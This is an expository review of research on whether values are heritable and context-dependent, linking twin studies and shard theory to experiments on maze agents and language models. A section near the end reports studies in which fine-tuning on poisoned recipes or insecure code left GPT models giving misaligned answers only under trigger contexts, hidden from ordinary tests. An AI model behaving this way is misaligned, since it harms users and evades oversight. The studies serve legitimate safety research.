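Values and attitudes are heritable too. *Beyond culture and the family*, a review of twin studies of values, found that identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins for most values in most studies. For political attitudes, *Political Attitude and Fertility* cites heritabilities from 0.30 to 0.64.

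*Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* explains that values passed on by example can produce the same pattern of family resemblance as genes. Studies of separated families help distinguish the two. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* cites a heritability of 0.56 for conservatism from a study of twins who grew up apart, so living with the same parents can't fully explain the resemblance.

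Even attitudes to new technologies can be heritable. In *Born to Fear the Machine?*, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) studied attitudes to robots and artificial intelligence in 162 pairs of Chinese twins. They estimated heritabilities of 27 to 49 per cent for four measures, including fear of robots and affinity towards them. The range excludes three kinds of anxiety about AI for which identical twins were not significantly more alike than fraternal twins. The estimates are also imprecise. For example, the estimate for worries about what robots will do to society was 32 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 15 to 47.

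Robots are too recent for humans to have evolved genes for disliking them, so any genetic influence must work through something more general. Tan and colleagues found some genetic overlap between fear of robots and a tendency to feel unfairly treated.

### Twins on film

Most of these studies rely on questionnaires, and twins may exaggerate their differences when they describe themselves. *Genetic and environmental influences on observed personality* (2001) avoided this by filming 168 identical and 132 fraternal pairs in 15 settings. The 120 judges had never met the twins. Each judge watched only one twin from each pair, in one setting, so no judge could compare the twins in a pair or let an impression from one setting influence ratings in another. Genes accounted for about 40 per cent of the differences in the combined ratings, close to the figure from questionnaires.

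Combining the ratings from all 15 settings gives an estimate of a person's overall level, or the elevation of their profile. Genes might also affect the profile's shape, as Mischel and Shoda's model implies. Peter Borkenau and colleagues investigated this in 2006 by studying twins' profiles across situations.

Comparing twins' profiles takes more care than comparing their averages. As at the summer camp, researchers must first remove the effect that each situation has on everyone, or even strangers' profiles will seem alike. Profiles are also noisy. If twins' profiles were no more stable than the camp children's profiles for verbal aggression, the profiles of two people with the same underlying pattern would correlate at only 0.47. A heritability of 0.24 would then mean that genes accounted for about half of the variation in the part of the profile that recurs (0.24/0.47).

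### Stability and life outcomes

According to recent research cited in *Increasing homozygosity is associated with a less open personality*, traits are moderately to highly consistent throughout life, though they also change, particularly in early adulthood. Genes are one likely source of this consistency. Schwaba and colleagues report that largely the same genetic variants are associated with conscientiousness in people's teens and in their sixties.

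Narrow tendencies are also stable and heritable. *Nuanced HEXACO* (Henry, Baker and colleagues, 2024) analysed answers to the individual questions in a HEXACO questionnaire. Answers to the typical question had a heritability of 0.30 and correlated at 0.57 across two years. Stability and heritability are therefore good evidence that people have lasting dispositions but poor evidence that those dispositions are broad. Doris could accept both findings and still say that most traits are local.

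Traits also predict important life outcomes over the long term. Funder cites a 2007 review by Brent Roberts and colleagues as evidence of this. Schwaba and colleagues write that traits predict health, wealth, work and relationships as strongly as any other differences between people that psychologists can measure.

This is compatible with the limit of about 0.30 on predicting single acts, because many life outcomes depend on thousands of acts. If behaviour in any two situations correlates at 0.15, a perfect measure of someone's general tendency would correlate at 0.39 with a single act but at 0.88 with the average of 20 acts in different situations. Real outcomes are harder to predict than this average because questionnaires are imperfect and outcomes also depend on things other than personality, such as whether a person's factory closes.

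A trait can predict an outcome without causing it, for example if childhood poverty affects both. Genetic scores rule out one alternative, that the outcome caused the trait, because being arrested can't change a person's DNA. In a large American study that Schwaba and colleagues describe, people with higher genetic scores for impulsive, rule-breaking behaviour were more likely to have been arrested, used illegal drugs or lost a job. But family background affects genetic findings about this kind of behaviour more than those about the Big Five, so upbringing may partly explain the link.

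Life outcomes don't show whether a trait or an if-then pattern caused them. An employee who shouts at her boss may lose her job, while one who shouts equally often at junior staff may keep his. Both would get the same score on a questionnaire about aggression, and the questionnaire would still predict dismissals reasonably well across a large workforce.

### Geoffrey Miller's objection to shard theory

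In *The heritability of human values*, an essay on LessWrong, Geoffrey Miller criticized shard theory as a relatively "Blank Slate" theory, in which people inherit a few crude reward systems and build all their other values through experience. If that were true, he argued, genes should have little to do with why some adults are more religious or conservative than others. Genetic influence should also fade as people gain experience, but the heritability of many characteristics rises with age.

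He also rejected Pope and Turner's argument that genes can't directly make us fear death because they contain no information about where in the brain the concept of death will form. By that reasoning, he wrote, genes couldn't build a heart or a spine either. Genes produce slightly different bodies and brains, and the ones that work best leave more descendants, so genes don't need to locate anything in the finished body.

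This reply explains how evolution could favour people who avoid death, but not how a brain that fears death develops. A commenter on the essay contrasted that fear with blinking. Babies are born able to blink, and the same genetic recipe can build the circuit in every child. But babies aren't born with a concept of death, so any recipe for fearing it must somehow work through what the child learns. Turner accepted that evolution shaped people to be afraid when they are likely to die, and denied only that genes can specify a circuit that becomes active when, and only when, someone thinks about death.

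Pope was surprised that anyone saw shard theory as a blank-slate theory. He guessed that genes explain about half of the variance in any given trait, including values. He said the theory is mainly about how genes influence values and doesn't predict a particular heritability, although it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism.

### How genes could act through learning

Turner has compared values with mathematical ability, which is heritable although evolution presumably never selected for algebra. Genes might influence mathematical ability by affecting how quickly certain brain regions learn, or how their neurons connect before learning starts. They might influence values in the same way. They could also affect how rewarding a child finds other people's approval.

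A toy model shows how this would produce heritable values. Two children start out equally inclined to share their toys or keep them. Each time an adult smiles at a child for sharing, the sharing shard grows stronger by 0.01 in the first child and by 0.03 in the second, whose genes make approval more rewarding. As before, the chance of following each shard is proportional to *e* raised to its strength, and the shard for keeping toys stays at strength zero.

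| Number of smiles | First child shares | Second child shares | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 10 | 52% | 57% | 5 points |
| 100 | 73% | 95% | 22 points |
| 500 | 99% | almost 100% | less than 1 point |

Identical twins would have the same sensitivity to approval, so given similar upbringings they would tend to share about equally often. A twin study would therefore find that sharing is heritable, even though neither twin has a gene for sharing.

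This idea has some tentative biological support. Schwaba and colleagues single out two genes, CADM2 and FOXP2, that DNA studies have linked to several personality traits. Both help regulate how connections between neurons change, particularly in the frontal cortex and the striatum, and they may affect how people learn from reward. But well over 1,000 places in the genome are now associated with the Big Five, each with a tiny effect, so two genes can't show how most genetic influence works.

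The model also weakens Miller's point about age, because the genetic difference between the children first grows with experience and then almost disappears. Steven Byrnes, whose account of the brain strongly influenced shard theory, gave a similar explanation in his reply to the essay. A girl whose genes would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her can't adopt them until she comes across them, perhaps as an adult. That would fit a finding by Eaves and colleagues, described in *Genes, Culture and Conservatism*, that genetic differences in conservatism appeared only after the age of 20. For personality, heritability may even fall with age. Kandler, Bratko and colleagues (2021) note in *How genetic and environmental variance in personality traits shift* that recent studies found such a decline, though the findings are inconsistent.

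The small effect of a shared home is harder for shard theory to explain. Parents provide many of a young child's rewards, so we might expect children who grow up together to develop similar values. Shard theorists could answer that siblings receive different rewards even from the same parents. For example, if two brothers tell the same joke at dinner, only the first gets a laugh. But many parents consistently praise all their children for honesty or hard work, and the theory doesn't explain why this does so little to make siblings alike.

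### What heritability can't show

Heritability describes differences within a population, so it can't explain values that everyone in the population shares. If every child in a country valued hospitality equally, the heritability of that value would be zero, whether it came from learning or from genes. Twin studies within one country also can't measure the effect of its culture as a whole, because all the twins grow up in it.

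Experience can still matter when heritability is high. A cheerful baby may get more smiles from adults, and these rewards may teach it to enjoy company. But if genes made the baby cheerful, an identical twin would get similar smiles, and a twin study would count the effect of the smiles as genetic. Adults also choose their surroundings. Schwaba and colleagues describe evidence that people genetically inclined towards openness tend to move to cosmopolitan neighbourhoods, which might make them even more open.

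Heritability is also too common to be strong evidence against any theory of learning. *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics* reports that a 2015 analysis of all published twin studies found behavioural traits to be about 50 per cent heritable on average. Geoffrey Miller is right that a theory would be false if it made values independent of genes, but shard theory doesn't require that independence.

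Miller and shard theorists mainly disagree about how specialised the inherited machinery is. Miller expects many specialised systems that evolved to deal with problems such as predators, mates and relatives. He attributed the claim that genes can't encode a fear of death to a failure of imagination. Byrnes agrees with Pope and Turner that people learn most of what they want, but he wouldn't call the inherited reward system "crude". He guesses that describing it would take thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult wants. Shard theorists move closer to Miller's view with each specialised detector they add to the reward system.

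Measuring rewards as well as genes would give better evidence. In the toy model, the children's genes make no difference until somebody smiles at them. If shard theory is right, genetic differences in a value should be small among people who have had little chance of the relevant rewards, and should depend on how strongly each person learns from those rewards. If the differences were just as large among people who had never had those rewards, a more specialised inherited system would be the better explanation. Finding a circuit, in the same place in every newborn's brain, that later responds only to thoughts of death would also support that explanation.

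## Tests on artificial neural networks

Artificial networks are easier to experiment on than people, because researchers can alter a network's internal activity or train another one on different rewards. Shard theory claims that a network's values depend on context and that its past rewards explain which values it has. Such experiments can test both claims, but most so far address only the first.

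### The maze agent

Shard theory's supporters began with a network that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained with rewards to steer a simulated mouse to cheese in randomly generated mazes. At each step, the network received a small picture of the whole maze and chose a direction. Reaching the cheese earned a reward and ended the run. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Heading for that corner was therefore always a good start, so the rewards could have strengthened a tendency to head for the corner as well as for the cheese.

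When researchers then put cheese anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes went towards the empty corner, and in a few mazes did neither. AI researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a network competently pursues a goal its designers didn't intend.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, a project that Turner supervised, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested whether the mouse's choices were predictable. They used about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner split at a fork. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4 per cent of these mazes, while a statistical model that used three distances was right in 82.4 per cent. The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese if the cheese was near the corner, only a few steps from the fork, or close to the fork in a straight line.

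Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has several goals and that features of the maze affect which one it pursues. But an agent with fixed values could also switch between cheese and corner. Suppose cheese is worth 10 to the mouse, the corner is worth 8, and each step subtracts 1. If the cheese is four steps away and the corner five, the cheese is the better choice (6 against 3). If the cheese is nine steps away and the corner still five, the corner is better (3 against 1).

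The effect of straight-line distance is harder to explain this way. A wall can put cheese two squares away in a straight line but twenty steps away by path, and only the steps should matter to a mouse that is weighing effort. If cheese that looks close is more attractive even when the walk is equally long, its attraction depends on how the situation appears from the fork. Turner had predicted this effect from shard theory before the project began.

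The effect of the cheese's straight-line distance from the fork is the least certain of the three. Leaving this distance out lowers the model's accuracy only from 82.4 to 81.7 per cent, partly because it usually rises and falls with the number of steps from the fork. Mini and colleagues also compared 13 networks trained with different sizes of cheese block. In all 13, the mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was near the corner or a few steps from the fork. Straight-line closeness to the fork had the predicted effect in only nine.

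Two other networks were trained with cheese in the top-right corner square or in a two-by-two block there. Neither pursued cheese outside the top-right area. When the cheese is always so close to the corner, finding one is nearly the same task as finding the other, so reward could do little to strengthen a separate tendency to pursue cheese. This fits shard theory's account of learning, although two networks are a small sample.

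### Changing the mouse's internal activity

Mini and colleagues also examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In 11 of these channels, high numbers appeared where the cheese was. The researchers replaced the numbers in these 11 channels with numbers recorded in a different maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, but in only 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly, but not only, information about the cheese's location.

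Next, they raised a single number in one channel, out of 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network. The mouse often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, but moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

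In another experiment, the researchers recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze. When they subtracted the difference from the network's activity, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. A similar edit, based on mazes with and without an open path to the extreme top right, made the mouse more likely to head for that corner. The two edits also worked together. The researchers could weaken one attraction and strengthen the other separately, which would be surprising if the network had only one goal.

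These edits may have changed the network's information about the maze rather than its values. In many mazes, subtracting the difference had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, and adding it did not make the mouse seek cheese more. The experiments are therefore better evidence that researchers found the network's information about cheese than that they found a cheese shard.

Later researchers have also used the task. The project *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* looked for the source of the corner-seeking in the same network. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilt the maze to study how to prevent goal misgeneralization, using a training method that focuses on the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result.

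### Predicting preferences from rewards

A stronger test of shard theory's account of learning would be to train many agents on different rewards and try to predict what each one will value. Brown and Young (2026) did almost exactly this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They rewarded agents for reaching a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Some agents had one stage of training, while others had a second stage with a different object or, sometimes, the same one. They trained 108 agents this way and later added 190 whose mazes also contained an object that earned no reward.

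They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, using 276 pairs and 100 runs for each pair. The training did not determine what an agent should do when it had to choose between, say, a green ring and a black diamond.

The choices nevertheless followed a simple rule. If every object has a score, the probability that an agent prefers object A to object B is

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(score of A − score of B)</sup>).

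Brown and Young estimated the scores of the original 108 agents from three quarters of the pairs. In 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

The scores also reflected the agents' training. Shape generally mattered more than colour. An agent that had learned to seek crosses in the first stage was still attracted to them after a second stage without crosses. If the goals in both stages shared a feature, such as being red, that feature became more attractive, and the second goal's new feature gained less attraction than it otherwise would have.

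To explain these patterns, Brown and Young borrowed from a 1972 psychological model of how animals learn associations. In their model, an object's score is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the values of the rewarded object's features until its score reaches a target. The following simplified version has a target of 4, all values start at zero, and every feature learns equally fast:

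| Training so far | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red diamond | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 1 | 2 |

After the first stage, the agent in the top row gives a red diamond a score of 2, because it already values red. It needs only 2 more points to reach the target, and red and diamond gain 1 each. An agent that trains on red diamonds from the start gives diamond a value of 2, so the earlier training halves the value diamond gains. The order of training also matters. The agents in the second and last rows trained on the same two objects, but the first would choose a blue cross over a blue diamond about 73 per cent of the time and the other only 27 per cent.

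Brown and Young's full model allows agents to learn some features faster than others and allows training on one feature to affect the value of another. It has 57 adjustable numbers, which all 298 agents share. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

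The experiment provides good evidence that researchers can predict a simple network's values from its rewards, and such predictions would make shard theory useful. But it used only one type of network and one type of task, with a single training run for each sequence of goals. Nobody knows whether such a short list of values would be enough for a more capable system.

The result offers less support for the claim that values depend on context. Each agent's scores were fixed, and a single ranking of objects predicted most of its choices. That resembles a general set of preferences more than a collection of values that different contexts activate. But the contexts differed only in which objects were present. Brown and Young didn't test whether an agent's ranking changed with how close each object looked, and the most interesting evidence for context-dependent goals in the cheese maze involved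 apparent distance.

### Context dependence in language models

Developers first train language models to predict large amounts of text, then train them further, partly with rewards, to be helpful and well behaved. Some researchers have studied the resulting models using ideas taken directly from the person-situation debate.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Personas*, cite CAPS as a reason to expect a model's personality to depend on the situation. They studied two fairly small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. Each model answered questions on 30 topics while prompted to act out either extreme of a Big Five trait, for example extraverted or introverted. They counted a neuron (a single unit in the network) as a persona neuron for a given trait and topic if it was active at least 10 percentage points more often under one prompt than under its opposite.

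The pattern of persona neurons changed considerably with the topic. On a map that placed similar patterns close together, the two most distant topics for the same trait were about as far apart as different traits were. Similar topics tended to be near each other, so the variation isn't just noise.

The comparison exaggerates the effect of topic, though. Thirty topics make 435 pairs for each trait, and the most distant of so many pairs will usually be much farther apart than a typical pair. The map also used how often each persona neuron was active, not the difference between the opposing prompts, so some of the distance could reflect the subject matter. Discussing cooking requires different information from discussing tax law, whatever the model's personality.

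Wei and colleagues also tested whether knowing the topic helps to control a model's personality. They strengthened the persona neurons identified for topics similar to that of the current question and had another model rate how strongly the answers showed the intended trait. On their own benchmark, this method scored 9.26 out of 10 on average, compared with 9.09 for an earlier method that used the same neurons for every topic. The small difference suggests that much of what controls these prompted personalities is shared across topics.

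Situationists in philosophy relied on experiments in which trivial circumstances seemed to change moral behaviour. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments on language models. They collected 30 short passages and 30 images, with equal numbers of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones, and placed them before unrelated moral questions. For example, a model might read about a foul smell and then have to choose whether to help or ignore a hit-and-run victim.

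Unpleasant passages generally made models less likely to choose the action that followed common moral rules. The effect was largest in Llama-3.2-3B, a small model. In scenarios with a clearly preferable answer, its probability of choosing that answer fell by over 30 percentage points on average. Effects were usually weaker in GPT-4.1, a much more capable model, and many were not statistically significant. Two models were also given images, which had similar but weaker effects.

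The 30-point figure compares an unpleasant passage with no passage. When the baseline was a neutral passage, the largest average drop in any model was only a little over 10 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, even pleasant passages reduced the rate of moral choices. Much of that model's drop therefore probably came from the extra text in the prompt rather than its unpleasantness.

The dime study observed each person only once. Shaw and colleagues improved on this by giving each model the same dilemmas with every passage. They showed that an irrelevant change of context can alter a model's choices, but the model may just be easily distracted rather than have a different value for each context. To show that contexts trigger different values, researchers would need to find that the same kind of passage activates the same recognisable value each time.

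### Broad traits and stable scores

In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) report that for each of the Big Five personality traits, they found a single part of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B that changes the model's behaviour in a similar way across many situations. Such parts should be hard to find if behaviour depended only on context. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once.

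For each trait, the researchers wrote 500 pairs of opposite reactions to the same situations and looked for features that were active much more often for one side of the pairs than the other. The conscientiousness feature, for example, was active for 347 of the conscientious reactions and 31 of the careless ones. When they reworded the reactions, the figures were 349 and 20, so the feature doesn't just respond to particular words. The evidence for the openness feature was weaker. After rewording, it was active for 208 reactions on one side and 113 on the other.

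Strengthening or weakening these features shifted the model's choices towards or away from the trait across a separate, varied set of situations. It also changed the model's performance on social tasks, with advantages and disadvantages similar to those psychologists associate with the traits in people.

Zhang and colleagues therefore showed that a single feature can act as a fairly general control, but not that the model normally relies on it. Strong coffee might make almost everyone more talkative in almost every situation, but that wouldn't mean caffeine explains why some people usually talk more than others. The average shift could also hide large differences between situations, since a feature that raised conscientiousness a lot at work and hardly at all at home would still raise the average.

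This makes the results easier to reconcile with those of Wei and colleagues. A model could have a broad feature that affects the elevation of its profile and other neurons that affect the profile's shape.

Other researchers test personality with questionnaires. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave four language models and two agent systems a Big Five questionnaire, with and without information about their circumstances. The circumstances were six places, such as a bar or an office, and six life events, such as a divorce or losing a job. The study collected 39,240 records.

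Without any such context, the scores barely changed when Yu and colleagues repeated the test five times. Places shifted some systems' scores more than others'. On a scale with a maximum of 60, Gemini 2.0 Flash gained up to 10 points in openness or extraversion, and Claude Sonnet 4 gained over 7 points on some traits in a bar. Among the life events, divorce and unemployment caused the largest changes.

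The agent systems show how hard it is to attribute these shifts to a network's values. An agent system is a language model with extra software that helps it carry out tasks. AutoGen's conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points in several places, whereas GPT-4o-mini's typically fell by about 2. AutoGen was running on GPT-4o-mini, so the surrounding software and instructions must have caused most of the difference.

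The questionnaire also measures something closer to a state than a trait. A person who rates themselves as sociable while imagining a noisy bar still has the same personality. Even Fleeson, who defended traits, expected states to change in this way.

Most of these experiments use prompts to give a model a personality, and such personalities are a poor substitute for human ones. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, compared simulated people with real Reddit users. When a language model acted out a fixed written profile, its behaviour varied far less across situations than real people's did. They came closer to the human data by first selecting an identity that suited the situation, such as parent or employee. But no system they tested reproduced how particular individuals responded to particular situations, which is what an if-then signature describes.

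Harry and Feng also offer a proof that fixed profiles, however detailed, can't reproduce such individual responses. The proof depends on two assumptions. It clearly needs assumptions of this kind, because the simulated people in Mischel and Shoda's program each had a fixed set of connections and still produced individual signatures. A fixed description can lead to varied behaviour if the system using it responds to the right combinations of person and situation, which current language models apparently do badly.

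### Triggers left by training

Prompted personalities reveal little about how values form, because the experimenter writes the personality into the prompt. A better approach is to change a model's training and see in which contexts its behavior changes. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in *Conditional misalignment*.

In one experiment, researchers trained models on recipes. Up to 30 per cent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The models then answered questions unrelated to recipes. When 20 per cent of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when someone said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when they were bored on a road trip. When asked how to make quick money,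 it gave misaligned answers 4.3 per cent of the time if the question mentioned the maritime industry and none if it didn't.

In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws, mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. When the prompt told it to format its answer as Python code, the rate was 25 per cent. The difference remained after the researchers trained models on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour.

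These models have something very like an if-then signature, and its cause is known. They misbehave in contexts that resemble the harmful part of their training, as shard theory would predict. Averaging their behaviour over ordinary questions would hide the misbehaviour almost completely. However, the models learned by imitating examples, without rewards, so the experiments support the idea that learning ties behaviour to context but do not show that reward does this.

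Studies that do use reward suggest that a language model's earlier training also matters a great deal. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, a 2026 conference paper, describes models trained with reward and punishment in a maze with no emotional content. The researchers identified a pattern of internal activity associated with each. Adding the punishment pattern during unrelated tasks made models more negative about themselves, more uncertain and more likely to refuse. Adding the reward pattern had the opposite effects.

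Adding the same patterns had these effects even before the maze training, and they were largely the same when the researchers replaced reward with imitation. So the reward training seems to have drawn on something the models had already learned from text. In Pope and Turner's story of the baby and the juice, reward builds values up from reflexes in a baby whose world model is nearly empty. Language models already have an elaborate world model when reward training begins, and a small reward can apparently engage a very general part of it.

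The rewards can also depend on that earlier learning. Developers often use a second network, called a reward model, to score a language model's answers during training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* and found that their values differed according to the language model each had started from. If a chatbot ends up valuing independence over loyalty, for example, a full record of its rewards might show which answers scored well, but explaining those scores could require examining the text the reward model first learned from.

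### Models in use

Studying models in everyday use avoids the artificial prompts of laboratory studies. For *Values in the Wild* (2025), Anthropic analysed about 308,000 conversations with its Claude models and identified 3,307 values that Claude expressed. Some, such as helpfulness, appeared in many kinds of conversation, while others were much more common in particular kinds. Claude tended to emphasise healthy boundaries when people asked for relationship advice, and historical accuracy when they discussed controversial events.

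This looks like a set of context-dependent values, but the subject of a conversation also determines which values are relevant. An adviser who always cared equally about boundaries and accuracy would still mention boundaries mostly to people with relationship problems. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need conversations in which both values were relevant and pointed to different answers.

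Shard theory would also have to explain where the pattern came from. Researchers could identify the rewarded training episodes that seem most likely to have taught a model to emphasise boundaries in relationship advice, then retrain copies of the model without them. If those episodes were responsible, the emphasis should weaken in these copies but remain in copies retrained with the same number of unrelated episodes removed instead.
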